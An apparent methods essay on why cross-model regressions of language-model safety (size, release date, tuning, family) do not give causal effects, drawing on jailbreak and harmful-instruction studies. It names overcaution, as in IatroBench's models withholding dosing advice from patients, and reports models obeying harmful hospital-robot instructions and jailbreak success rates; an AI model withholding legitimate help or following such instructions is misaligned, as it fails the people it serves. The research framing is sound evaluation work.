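Education has the smallest of the mutually adjusted ratios but the largest total effect. If the arrows ran the other way, from income to education, the total effects would be 2.48 for income and 1.44 for education. The ranking therefore depends on the diagram. Green and Popham consider the first diagram, in which education affects income, more plausible because people usually finish school before they start earning.

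In a cross-model regression, size, training tokens and release date might all reflect how much a developer invested in a model. Suppose that each standard deviation of investment lowers the violation rate by 10 points and that the three measures have no effects of their own. Suppose also that each pair of measures has a correlation of 0.9, only because all three reflect investment. In a regression on size alone, the size coefficient is −9.5 points per standard deviation. In a regression on all three measures, each coefficient is −3.4, and adding a fourth measure of the same kind would shrink each coefficient to −2.6.

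The effect of investment is the same in every version, but the coefficients shrink as the analyst adds measures of investment. None of the coefficients measures the effect of changing size alone, which is zero in this example. An analyst interested in investment as a whole could combine the measures into one index, but a developer could not use the index to decide which measure to change.

### One label for many treatments

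A developer who reads a tuning coefficient needs to know what "tuned" means. Researchers defining an effect usually assume consistency, which means that a model's observed score is the score it would have had if someone had deliberately given it the treatment named in the dataset. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* illustrates the problem of vague treatments with the example of starting to breastfeed. "Starting" may have no single effect on a baby's weight, because some mothers continue for three months, others stop sooner, and some also use formula.

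The absence of a treatment can be clearer than the treatment itself. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, a study of liver transplants, treats donor livers of different quality as different versions of the treatment, but going without a transplant as having only one version. "Untuned" is vaguer, because it might describe a base model, a model with instruction tuning, or one that learned to refuse by copying another model's answers.

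Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, show how much can vary under one label. They gave six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the same initial training on examples of good answers. They then applied DPO using the same 10,000 safety prompts, changing only how they obtained the preferred and rejected answers.

In one version, the model being trained wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. In a second version, the reward model picked from answers by six models, and in a third, from answers by eleven. A fourth version used no reward model and always labeled GPT-4o's answer as better than the trained model's own. The researchers tested each trained model with 100 harmful prompts and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o rated the response at the most harmful of five levels.

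| Model | Own answers | Answers from six models | Answers from eleven models | GPT-4o's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10% | 39% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 26% | 30% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1% | 3% | 4% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3% | 17% | 5% | 52% |
| Qwen2 7B | 27% | 45% | 30% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 40% | 39% | 66% |

The first three columns give the fairest comparison because all three versions used a reward model. Training on a model's own answers gave the lowest rate every time, although with 100 prompts some gaps could be due to chance. Another version of Llama 3.1, trained to prefer answers that people had chosen over the model's own, had a rate of 64%. A dataset would list all of these Llama models as the same size and tuned with DPO, yet their rates ranged from 16% to 64%. The source of the answers affected capability much less. In a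 separate experiment that used general prompts instead of safety prompts for DPO, Llama 3.1's average score on five general tests varied by only about 2 points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can easily learn to tell another author's answers from its own by their style, without learning what makes an answer safe. In one test of this idea, they matched the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers, but the attack success rate fell only from 51% to 49%. The source of the answers made a large difference under both scoring methods, but the ranking of the versions depended on the method. When they counted an attack as successful unless the response contained certain refusal phrases, training on the model's own answers never beat the eleven-model version.

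A tuning coefficient therefore averages over the versions of tuning in the dataset. If developers switched to a better version, the coefficient would change even though no version had become more effective. Other coefficients can change too. If developers of large models use better preference data, a yes-or-no tuning column can't record the difference, and the regression will attribute some of the benefit to size.

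### Missing combinations and undisclosed recipes

Few large released models lack preference tuning, apart from base models meant for further training. Without large untuned models, a regression can only estimate the effect of tuning on large models by extrapolating from small ones. For example, among the four invented models from the start, the untuned ones had violation rates of 80% at 1 billion parameters and 70% at 10 billion, and the tuned ones had 50% at 10 billion and 40% at 100 billion.

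The regression predicts a rate of 60% for an untuned model with 100 billion parameters, which implies that tuning lowers the rate by 20 points at that size. But nobody built that model, and if its rate would have been 85% because it was much more capable, then tuning lowered the rate by 45 points. The four data points would be the same in either case. Adding an interaction between size and tuning would not help, because the regression would still extend the line through the two untuned models.

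König and colleagues call the missing requirement conditional positivity, which means that every treatment must occur at each combination of the covariates the analyst adjusts for. Each extra covariate makes this harder to satisfy. Three size bands, three release years, four developers and a yes-or-no tuning variable produce 72 combinations, so forty models must leave at least 32 of them empty. The regression still produces a coefficient, because it assumes that linear relationships hold across the empty combinations.

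The analyst often can't tell which combination a model belongs to. Developers of proprietary models routinely keep parameter counts secret, and many open-weight developers don't publish their data mix, which may have thousands of components. König and colleagues say that researchers therefore usually leave out most of the recipe and assume a simple relationship between the few remaining covariates and the score.

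### A ranking of five models

When developers don't disclose how they trained their models, a researcher may have to rank them by judgment. Gringras (2026) did this for six models in *IatroBench* before testing them, using public information about their safety training. Llama 4 Maverick ranked lowest and Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The ranking relied on quite different kinds of evidence. The note beside Claude listed its training methods, while the note beside Mistral Large read "European safety philosophy".

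Gringras measured a gap in withheld medical advice rather than a violation rate. The study used 22 pairs of cases, with one case in each pair written as if from a patient and the other as if from a doctor. For example, Claude gave a psychiatrist a schedule for reducing a dose of the sedative alprazolam but refused to give one to a patient who was about to run out. Each response received a score from 0 to 4 for harmful omissions, and the gap was the score for the patient version minus the score for the doctor version. Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would have larger gaps.

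GPT-5.2 was left out because it often returned blank answers. The other five models, ordered from least to most safety training, had gaps of 0.38, 0.37, 0.18, 0.31 and 0.65. The rank correlation between training and gap was 0.10, with a one-sided p-value of 0.475, so a random ordering would produce a correlation at least this high almost half the time.

This does not show that safety training has no effect on the gap. With five models, the correlation had to be at least 0.9 to meet the usual 5% threshold. Of the 120 possible orders, only the predicted one and the four that swap one pair of neighbors reach that value. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.79 to 0.85, and a separate test did not establish that the correlation was close to zero.

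The choice of judge also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored these responses, including its own. When Gemini 3 Flash scored a larger set, Claude's gap was only 0.06 and Llama's was 0.83. If the model with the least safety training has the largest gap, the rank correlation cannot be above zero, whatever the order of the other four.

Adjusting for size and release date would have meant estimating four numbers from five models, even if every developer had published its model's size. A researcher would need about 70 models, all unrelated to one another, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with a one-sided test.

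## A published safety regression read coefficient by coefficient

Nakao and Takemoto's study of hospital robots includes a regression with only two covariates and an adjustment for model family, so it is simple enough to read line by line. The study also includes a paired comparison that avoids some of the regression's problems.

### How the study scored the models

The simulated patient room contained three patients, a nurse, a visitor and equipment such as a life-support machine. The researchers gave each model a description of the room and of 11 robot skills, such as picking up an object or switching a machine on or off, and then gave it one instruction. The model could refuse or reply with a command. The simulation assumed that valid commands worked, so the scores measure the models' plans rather than the behavior of a physical robot.

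The 270 harmful instructions cover nine categories, with 30 in each. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them but kept refusing for three categories, including physical abuse, so the researchers used the smaller GPT-4.1 mini for those. The judge, GPT-5.4, counted a response as a violation if it broke at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The two researchers checked 45 responses by hand and found the judge's scores consistent with their own view. They acknowledge that relying heavily on GPT models may have introduced shared biases.

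A model that refuses everything would have a violation rate of zero. To detect such models, the researchers wrote a harmless version of each instruction. Only one of the 72 models refused more than half of the harmless instructions, and the correlation between the refusal rate on harmless instructions and the violation rate on harmful ones was −0.10. Low violation rates therefore did not generally come from refusing everything.

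### The regression table

The regression covers only open-weight models, because the developers of the proprietary models do not publish parameter counts. The study has 46 open-weight models. The regression excludes one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, because the dataset has no other model from its family. The remaining 45 are from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families.

| Term | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval | Meaning |
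|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.692 | 0.648 to 0.735 | 69.2% violation rate at average size and date |
| Size (logarithm) | −0.105 | −0.154 to −0.055 | 10.5 points lower per standard deviation |
| Release date | −0.130 | −0.176 to −0.085 | 13.0 points lower per standard deviation |
| Variance of family baselines | below 0.001 | not given | no detectable difference between families |

The study's table labels these "standardized coefficients", but only the covariates are standardized. The violation rate is still a share between 0 and 1, so multiplying a coefficient by 100 gives percentage points. The residual variance is 0.022, so actual violation rates typically differ from the regression's estimates by about 15 percentage points.

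Nakao and Takemoto also ran a logistic regression on the 12,150 individual responses from these models. Its coefficients were −0.608 for size and −0.692 for date, which multiply the odds of a violation by 0.54 and 0.50. If a model has a violation rate of 50%, the regression predicts a rate of about 35% for a model of the same date that is one standard deviation larger. The result therefore does not depend on fitting a straight line to percentages. The logistic regression can't remove confounding, though, because the responses come from the same 45 models.

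The 45 models in the regression include 14 that other teams or the original developers adapted for medicine. The study doesn't state this directly, but it follows from the counts, because all 14 are among the 46 open-weight models and the regression dropped only DeepSeek. The other 31 are general-purpose models, some of which are related to the medical ones. Because the estimated variation between families was zero, the standard errors are calculated as if all 45 models were unrelated.

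### Model size

The size coefficient has no causal meaning without a causal diagram, and the study does not provide one. In the most favorable plausible diagram, release date influences both size and violation rate, and size influences the violation rate directly and through preference tuning:

$$\text{date} \to \text{size}, \qquad \text{date} \to \text{rate}, \qquad \text{size} \to \text{tuning} \to \text{rate}, \qquad \text{size} \to \text{rate}$$

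If nothing else influences both size and violation rate, −10.5 points is the total effect of size, including any part that works through tuning. The regression can't estimate the direct effect because it doesn't include tuning as a covariate.

A second diagram adds the developer's resources, the hidden cause in one of the earlier invented examples:

$$\text{resources} \to \text{size}, \qquad \text{resources} \to \text{other safety work} \to \text{rate}$$

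The size coefficient is then confounded. Suppose that, among models of the same date, each extra standard deviation of size comes with 0.4 standard deviations more resources, and that each extra standard deviation of resources lowers the violation rate by 20 points. Resources would then account for 8 of the 10.5 points, leaving a total effect of size of −2.5 points.

A hidden cause could also make size look less protective than it is. Llama models had high violation rates even at 70 billion parameters, and they would have this effect if they are larger than average and have high rates for reasons unrelated to size.

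Size might lower the violation rate by helping models recognize less obvious harm. Models obeyed instructions to delay emergency care or change the settings of medical devices more often than instructions to steal supplies or smash equipment. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that the harm in theft and destruction is easier to recognize from the wording. But the study does not report how the effect of size varies between categories, and even a larger effect where harm is less obvious would not rule out the second diagram.

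### Release date

Taken literally, the effect of release date is zero, because a developer can change the date without changing the model. A model finished in January 2025 would give the same answers to the same 270 instructions whether the developer published it then or a year later.

The date coefficient must therefore stand for things that changed over time. Demographers have the same problem with year of birth. People whose mothers were pregnant during the Dutch famine of 1944–45 had worse health later in life, but nobody can change when a person was born. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* (Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues, 2017) treats the "effect" of a birth year as shorthand for the effects of its consequences, so the intervention to imagine here is preventing the famine.

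Researchers disagree about whether a variable must be manipulable to count as a cause. Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020), in *Causal Diagrams*, quote the statistician Paul Holland's slogan "no causation without manipulation", but add that the effects of traits such as sex and ancestry can be of scientific interest. They advise defining a hypothetical intervention before drawing arrows from such a variable. For release date, possible interventions include using newer preference data, more training text, better filtering and training on the outputs of more cautious models. A developer could make each of these changes separately, and the date coefficient does not show how much any of them contributes.

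Nakao and Takemoto think the coefficient reflects better alignment methods. That is plausible, but the regression measures only the change over time that size doesn't explain. Economists similarly measure technological progress as the growth in output that labor and capital don't explain, called the Solow residual. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), researchers usually estimate progress in AI algorithms in the same way, as the gain in capability that training compute doesn't explain. Such a residual includes the effects of everything the analyst left out. Here it would include any effect of longer training, since the regression adjusts for parameters but not for the amount of training text.

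The regression also assumes that a later date lowers the violation rate equally at every size. The analogous assumption appears to be wrong for capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that developers at the frontier of compute gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while developers of small models gained far less. If safety methods also improved more for large models, −13.0 points would be an average over the sizes in this dataset. The true figure might be −6 points for a model one standard deviation below average size and −20 for a model one standard deviation above it. Adding an interaction between size and date to the regression could test for this.

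Even in the more favorable diagram, reading both coefficients as total effects would be the Table 2 fallacy. The size coefficient is a total effect. But date influences size in that diagram, so size is a mediator for date, and the date coefficient leaves out any change in violation rates that came from developers building larger or smaller models over time.

The hidden resources in the second diagram can also bias the date coefficient, for the reason Whitfill gives in the case of algorithmic progress. If model sizes grew over the period and developers with better safety practices built larger models than their contemporaries, the coefficient would be too close to zero.

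### Model family

Nakao and Takemoto take the lack of variation between family baselines to suggest that the differences between open-weight families largely reflect size and recency rather than how each family's developers train and align their models. They call the result "suggestive rather than conclusive" because there are only four families.

The warning matters because the regression can estimate the variance between families' baselines at zero even when the baselines differ. With four families of about 11 models each and as much noise as in this study, this would happen in roughly 27% of datasets if the baselines' true standard deviation were 5 points, and in about 8% if it were 10 points. These figures assume that a family's baseline is unrelated to the size and date of its models. If they are related, a false zero is more likely.

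Model family and release date are probably related here. All the Llama models belong to the Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 series, which Meta released in 2024, while the dataset includes newer generations of Qwen and Gemma. If something about Llama raised violation rates in every year, the regression could attribute much of the gap to release date and little to the family baseline. Llama's rates may instead be high because the models are old. With no recent Llama models, the data can't easily separate the two explanations.

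Other results in the study suggest a larger role for family. The 17 Llama models had an average violation rate of 80.7%, and every one exceeded 60%. Nakao and Takemoto note that the rates stayed high at 70 billion parameters and write that training data and alignment procedures seem to influence safety more than size alone does. They also found that the decline over time was weak or irregular in the Qwen family. If time were the main reason for lower rates, the decline should be visible within a family that spans several generations.

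The two statements about family can both be true if release date explains Llama's high rates and size matters less. But the conclusion that alignment practices matter little "per se" does not follow, because release date partly measures those practices.

The label "Llama" also covers more than one set of alignment practices. Two of the 14 medical models come from Gemma and at most two from Qwen, so at least ten come from Llama. More than half of the 17 Llama models are therefore medical versions, most of them tuned by teams outside Meta. The 17 models mainly share Meta's initial training, not its safety tuning.

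The estimate of zero also doesn't apply to proprietary models, which the regression left out. Claude models had an average violation rate of 13.5%, and size and recency may or may not explain the gap between Claude and Llama.

### Why standardized coefficients do not rank causes

Nakao and Takemoto describe the date and size effects as "of comparable magnitude"; they do not conclude from the larger date coefficient that recency matters more. Even the comparison they do make depends on which models they tested.

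When only the covariates are standardized, each coefficient is

$$\beta^* = \beta \times s_x$$

where $\beta$ is the change in violation rate per original unit, such as a tenfold increase in size, and $s_x$ is the standard deviation of the covariate in the sample. A coefficient can be large because the covariate matters a lot or because the sample covers a wide range of it.

The study does not report the standard deviations of size and release date, so suppose for illustration that they are 0.6 for the logarithm of size (about a factor of four) and 240 days for release date. The coefficients would then mean −17.5 points per tenfold increase in size and about −20 points per year. If the researchers added enough very large and very small models to raise the standard deviation of size to 0.9, the size coefficient would become −15.8, larger in magnitude than the date coefficient, although neither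 relationship had changed. If they tested only models released within a few months of one another, with a standard deviation of 30 days, the date coefficient would shrink to −1.6.

The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* demonstrates the problem with simulated populations. In one simulation, a covariate has a slope of 1 and a standard deviation of 9 in the first population, and a slope of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 in the second. The standardized coefficients are about 9 and 8, so the covariate appears to matter more in the population where its effect is half as large. This happens even though both populations measure the covariate in the same units, whereas size and release date have no common unit.

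The published standard errors suggest that the choice of sample has already affected the comparison. This is an ordinary regression because there is no variation between families. In an ordinary regression with two covariates, the standard errors are equal if both covariates have a standard deviation of 1 among the models analyzed. Here they are 0.025 for size and 0.023 for date, so the researchers must have standardized at least one covariate over a different set of models, perhaps one that included DeepSeek, which has 685 billion parameters. If they had standardized both over the 45 models analyzed, the date coefficient would be about 1.35 times the size coefficient instead of 1.24 times.

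Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986), in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, objected to using either as a measure of effect, decades before Greenland and Westreich named the Table 2 fallacy. Wurm and Reitan (2025), in *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses*, review later criticism and see advantages in the semipartial correlation, which is the correlation between the outcome and the part of a covariate that the other covariates can't predict. The semipartial correlation can show how much a covariate adds to a prediction, but it also depends on the spread of the sample, so it can't rank causes either.

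Even with better units, we could not tell from the coefficients which covariate matters more to a developer. Making a model ten times larger is very expensive, and a developer can make a model a year newer only by changing how it is trained.

### "Determinants" and associations

In the abstract, Nakao and Takemoto call size and release date "the primary determinants of safety performance among open-weight models". Some medical researchers use "determinant" for any predictor, but many readers will take it to mean a cause. "Primary" is also hard to justify, since the regression compared size and date only with model family. It included no data on preference tuning or training text, which may matter more than size or date.

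The methods section is more careful. It describes the analyses as "descriptive and exploratory" and states that the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. The results section reports that larger models "tend to be safer", which accurately describes the data, but later reports that size and date had "significant independent negative effects". "Independent" here means only that the regression adjusted each coefficient for the other covariate.

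In the discussion, the researchers write that the findings are consistent with scale and better alignment methods each improving safety, and they repeat their caution about the number of families. But they predict that the gap between families will probably narrow as newer and larger models replace the current ones. This prediction depends on reading the associations as causal. If Llama's rates are high because of its training data, a newer and larger Llama trained on similar data might be no safer. The limitations section covers the simulation, the single judge and the range of instructions, but not the possibility that something else influences both size and safety.

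### The paired test of medical models

Nakao and Takemoto used a different design to test whether adapting a model for medicine makes it safer. They paired each of the 14 medical models with its general-purpose counterpart and compared their violation rates. The medical models' rates were 3.4 points lower on average, but only 7 of the 14 had a lower rate than their counterpart. If medical training made no difference, a result at least this extreme would occur by chance 45% of the time (p = 0.451).

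Pairing removes many of the differences that confound the regression. Both models in a pair have the same number of parameters and the same initial training data, so neither size nor that data can explain a gap between their scores. The researchers did not have to measure the data or assume that its effect is linear.

The remaining difference is everything that happened after the two models' training diverged, which can include much more than medical material. For *UltraMedical*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 base models on about 410,000 medical and 190,000 general examples, then used preference tuning with data that included a safety collection. If the counterpart is Meta's own chat version, as seems likely, the comparison is between two complete tuning recipes.

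The UltraMedical models had lower violation rates than their counterparts, and Nakao and Takemoto conclude that medical training can preserve safety. But the Llama 3 versions started from a model that had no chat or safety tuning to preserve. The lower rates may be due to the safety data that the UltraMedical team added.

The other recipes differ from this one and from each other. Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025), in *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, trained models on 2 million examples, merged their parameters with those of similar models, and then applied DPO to make them resist jailbreaks. The Aloe models still had higher violation rates than their counterparts in the robot study. Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues (2024), in *Med42-v2*, used preference tuning for nearly the opposite purpose, training Med42 to answer clinical questions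 that general-purpose models often decline as a precaution.

An average of −3.4 points over such different treatments doesn't predict the effect of any one of them. It also doesn't show that the average effect is zero, because a moderate effect could easily go undetected in 14 pairs. The pairs are also not independent. At least ten of the medical models come from Llama 3 or 3.1, mostly with 8 or 70 billion parameters, so several must share a counterpart. An unusually low rate for one Llama model would make every medical model paired with it look less safe.

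The study's cleanest comparison changes only the prompt. For the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, the researchers added reminders to be responsible and not to generate harmful content. They compared each model with itself, so its size, training data, tuning and release date stayed the same. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, and 15 of the 17 models improved. The effect varied widely between models. With the reminders, the smaller MedGemma model's refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%.

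## Testing the associations with training experiments

A developer can test whether a cross-model coefficient reflects a causal effect by changing a model's training and scoring the result. Few researchers have examined the same association both across models and by experiment, so we don't have a reliable estimate of how often these associations hold up. In existing experiments, some hold up, some shrink, and some depend on what other training the models received.

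### Web data and truthfulness

Liu and colleagues ran regressions on 92 models and then tested two of the results by training new models. All 92 were base models, so differences in preference tuning could not confound the results.

The regressions used decision trees, which can capture curves and interactions that a linear regression would miss. A decision tree sorts models with a series of questions, such as whether a model has more than 10 billion parameters, and the regression adds up the outputs of 50 or 100 small trees to predict a score. The researchers started with parameters and training tokens, then repeatedly added whichever covariate reduced the prediction error most. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the average error fell from 2.75 to 2.29 percentage points. Always guessing the median score gave an error of only 3.72 points, so the models' scores did not differ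 much.

The association between web data and worse truthfulness came from one of the added covariates, the share of web-like text in what a model wrote from an empty prompt. This share is closely correlated with the share of web text in the model's training data, but it results from all of the model's training, and a developer can't set it directly.

### Why Shapley values are not effects

A collection of trees has no coefficients, so Liu and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to see how each covariate influenced the predictions. The calculation starts from the average prediction, reveals the inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the prediction across all possible orders.

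In a common version, the calculation averages over the whole dataset for any input it has not yet revealed. With a linear regression, revealing covariate $j$ then changes the prediction by the same amount in every order:

$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \bar x_j)$$

The Shapley value is the coefficient multiplied by the model's distance from the average, so it has all the coefficient's problems. In the invented example, size raises the violation rate by 3 points directly and lowers it by 5 through extra tuning. A model one standard deviation larger than average, with the usual tuning for its size, gets a Shapley value of +3 for size and −5 for tuning, although the total effect of size is −2. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) makes the general point that this version of the Shapley value can represent only direct effects, so it ignores root causes that act through other variables.

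Another version takes account of correlations between the inputs, but it can give a value to an input that has nothing to do with the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The test result follows the equation

$$\text{glucose} = 85 + 0.4 \times \text{carbohydrate} + 40 \times \text{diabetes} + \text{noise}$$

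Carbohydrate is in grams, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and whether a patient has it is unrelated to what they ate that morning.

Suppose the result is 129. On that evidence alone, the chance of diabetes is still 15%. If the patient ate 85 grams of carbohydrate, the chance falls to 0.3%, because the breakfast explains the high reading. If the patient ate only 35 grams, it rises to 91%. The Shapley value of the larger breakfast averages the change when the calculation reveals breakfast first and the change when it reveals glucose first:

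$$\tfrac12\,(0.15 - 0.15) + \tfrac12\,(0.003 - 0.15) \approx -0.07$$

Glucose is a collider between breakfast and diabetes, and half of the calculation holds it fixed, so a large breakfast appears to lower the chance of diabetes by 7 percentage points. Martin and Haufe's correction treats the other inputs as if someone had set them, which gives breakfast a value of zero. But the correction requires a causal diagram, which the data don't include.

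Web-like writing could cause the same problem in the truthfulness regression, because it depends on the data mix and on many other training choices that might affect truthfulness. The documentation of SHAP, the usual software for these calculations, includes *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. In it, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP's creator, Scott Lundberg, caution against assuming that SHAP identifies which inputs to change in order to change an outcome. Liu and colleagues also write that causal claims need experiments.

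### A check with 460-million-parameter models

In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues trained models with 460 million parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. Each run took about six hours on eight GPUs. All settings except the mixture were the same.

| Web share of training text | Margin loss on TruthfulQA (lower is better) | Accuracy on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2363 | 28.86% |
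| 50% | 0.2342 | 28.40% |
| 90% | 0.2462 | 28.03% |

The margin loss compares the probabilities a model assigns to the best false answer and the best true one. It is positive in every row, so all three models on average assigned a higher probability to the false answer. The model with 90% web text did worst on both measures, as the regression had predicted. From 30% to 50% web text, accuracy fell slightly but the margin loss improved.

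Liu and colleagues are generous in describing the results as largely confirming their predictions, with the margin loss at 50% as an exception. They had switched to measures of loss because they expected differences in accuracy to be too small to be significant, so accuracy is weak support where it disagrees with loss. Accuracy varies by only 0.83 percentage points, or about seven of the test's 817 questions. With one training run per mixture, we also can't tell how much the scores would vary by chance.

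The experiments gave more support to the association with computer code. The regressions suggested that 15 to 25% code was a good compromise between programming and ordinary language. In the experiments, raising the share from 10% to 25% reduced the loss on a programming test from 1.533 to 1.331, and raising it to 30% brought no further gain. Over the same range, the loss on predicting the last word of a passage rose slightly, from 3.406 to 3.426.

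Even a perfect confirmation would not have shown the effect of web data alone, because the shares of a mixture must add up to 100% and more web text means less of something else. Liu and colleagues reduced all the other sources in proportion. A developer who replaced only books or only code with web text might get a different result.

### Models and their descendants

Pretraining a model for every comparison is expensive, so some researchers compare existing models that have a common ancestor, such as the 14 medical pairs in the hospital robot study. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Li, Zhen and colleagues made several such comparisons among 32 open models from 13 families. Their outcome was the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe response.

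Some of the 32 are smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1 by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's step-by-step reasoning. Li and colleagues found that distillation generally made models less safe. In the most extreme case, the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 7.9% to 58.6% on one set of prompts under one type of attack. But the same type of attack succeeded less often against the distilled versions of Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 32B than against the originals.

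As with the medical pairs, size and initial training data can't explain the gaps, but these pairs don't all measure the same change. DeepSeek trained one model from an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had already learned to refuse harmful requests and could lose that behavior. It trained another from a base version of Qwen2.5 32B, which had little training in refusal and so had less of that behavior to lose.

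Some models allow an even closer comparison because the user can switch their reasoning on or off, so the training is identical in both conditions. Li and colleagues compared four such models on a test called SorryBench, counting a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful. On average, the models gave unsafe responses to 9.3% of prompts without reasoning and 16.3% with it. Counting only final answers, the rate with reasoning was 10.8%, so most of the gap came from harmful reasoning before a safe answer. In a regression on this score, the coefficient for reasoning would also mix harmful reasoning with harmful answers, and adjusting for more covariates would not separate them.

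Reasoning also affected models differently. It lowered GLM-4.5-Air's rate from 14.9% to 12.3% but tripled Qwen3 32B's. Under the strongest attacks in the study, reasoning made most models safer.

### Model size with the same training data

Li and colleagues found no general relationship between size and safety across their 32 models. Larger models were easier to attack within most families, but harder to attack in Google's Gemma family. Nakao and Takemoto found lower violation rates among larger models. The coefficients need not agree, because the two studies used different models and outcomes, and Li and colleagues recorded each model's worst result over several types of attack. Neither study shows how changing size alone affects safety.

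The Pythia models come close to that experiment because EleutherAI trained them at ten sizes on the same text. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) adapted them for classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam, and then added text to the inputs that was designed to make the models answer wrongly. Their models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters.

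Without safety training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. When models judged whether a movie review was positive, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference on a task comparing the lengths of two words.

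Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training, in which a model is trained on examples that have fooled it. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness but more computation overall, because each example takes more computation to process. A larger model is therefore the better choice if a developer is short of examples, and a smaller one is better if computing power is the limit.

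These results suggest that the size coefficient in a cross-model regression depends on how much safety training the models have had. Howe and colleagues also tested chat versions of Qwen2.5, which their developer had already safety-trained, and found that every increase in size made the model harder to attack. They believe that larger models had learned more from the same safety training. The comparison is not exact, because the chat models wrote answers to harmful questions while the others classified text. If their explanation is right, though, safety training changes the effect of size as well as mediating part of it.

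### The same tuning for different models

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly how a model's size and family influence its response to safety tuning. The researchers gave extra DPO training to a small and a large chat model from each of two families, Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion). Each training pair contained a safe answer to a harmful question and the model's own unsafe answer. The tests used topics and attack styles absent from the training.

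Before the extra training, the larger models were considerably safer on the two hardest tests, so a cross-model regression on these four models would have given size a protective coefficient. After about 1,000 training examples, Llama 8B was safer than Qwen 72B. The training lowered attack success rates by 10 to 30 percentage points overall, and the reduction depended more on model family than on model size. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues searched the developers' technical reports for a difference that might explain this and found none.

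The procedure differed slightly between models. The researchers trained each model on its own unsafe answers, so the full training sets ranged from 2,153 to 6,410 examples, with the fewest for the safest models. They also set the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, ten times higher for the large models than for the small ones. Comparisons between families at a given size are therefore more reliable than comparisons between sizes.

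After training on close to 4,000 examples, the largest Llama model also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. An analyst who measured only attack success would have counted the training as a complete success.

How a developer tunes a model can matter as well as how much. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning objectives, which define what the training should optimize. They included DPO, ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and ORPO, which combines imitation with a comparison of good and bad answers. The researchers trained models on harmless material such as math problems and measured whether this made them easier to jailbreak.

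With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the objectives gave similar results, and a model's family mattered more. By 400,000 tokens, the objectives' results had begun to differ. With 800,000 tokens of math problems, Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 8.7% under ORPO and solved 60.0% of problems on a math test. Under inoculation prompting, in which some training prompts explicitly ask for bad behavior so that the model learns to link it to such requests, the attack success rate was 9.3% and the model solved 73.5% of the problems. An analyst comparing lightly tuned models would conclude that family matters a lot and the objective hardly matters, but might reach a different conclusion with more heavily tuned models.

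Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning and DPO increase vulnerability the most, but their averages over all amounts of training do not show this clearly. For Llama trained on math, the average attack success rate was 8.5% with supervised fine-tuning, 9.1% with DPO, and 11.5% with a method that should have been safer because it penalizes moving away from the original model. On the other three training sets, the six averages differed by at most 1.6 points, within their margins of error. The averages could hide a difference that appears only with long training, but fewer results would then support the conclusion.

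The data also differed between methods more than the phrase "data fixed" suggests. DPO and ORPO need rejected answers, and the researchers used unsafe ones, so these two methods included safety training that supervised fine-tuning did not.

The order of training can matter too. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used DPO on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models acted as agents with simulated tools, on tasks such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. All four had received safety training from their developers, but they scored poorly on safety because they tended to act before gathering enough information.

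Plaut trained some models for helpfulness alone and others for safety first and then helpfulness. The share of the safety gain that survived was

$$\frac{\text{safety}(\text{safety, then helpfulness}) - \text{safety}(\text{helpfulness only})}{\text{safety}(\text{safety only}) - \text{safety}(\text{helpfulness only})}$$

This came to 84%. Two models with the same helpfulness training can therefore have very different safety scores because of their earlier training. A dataset that records only the last stage would omit that earlier training.

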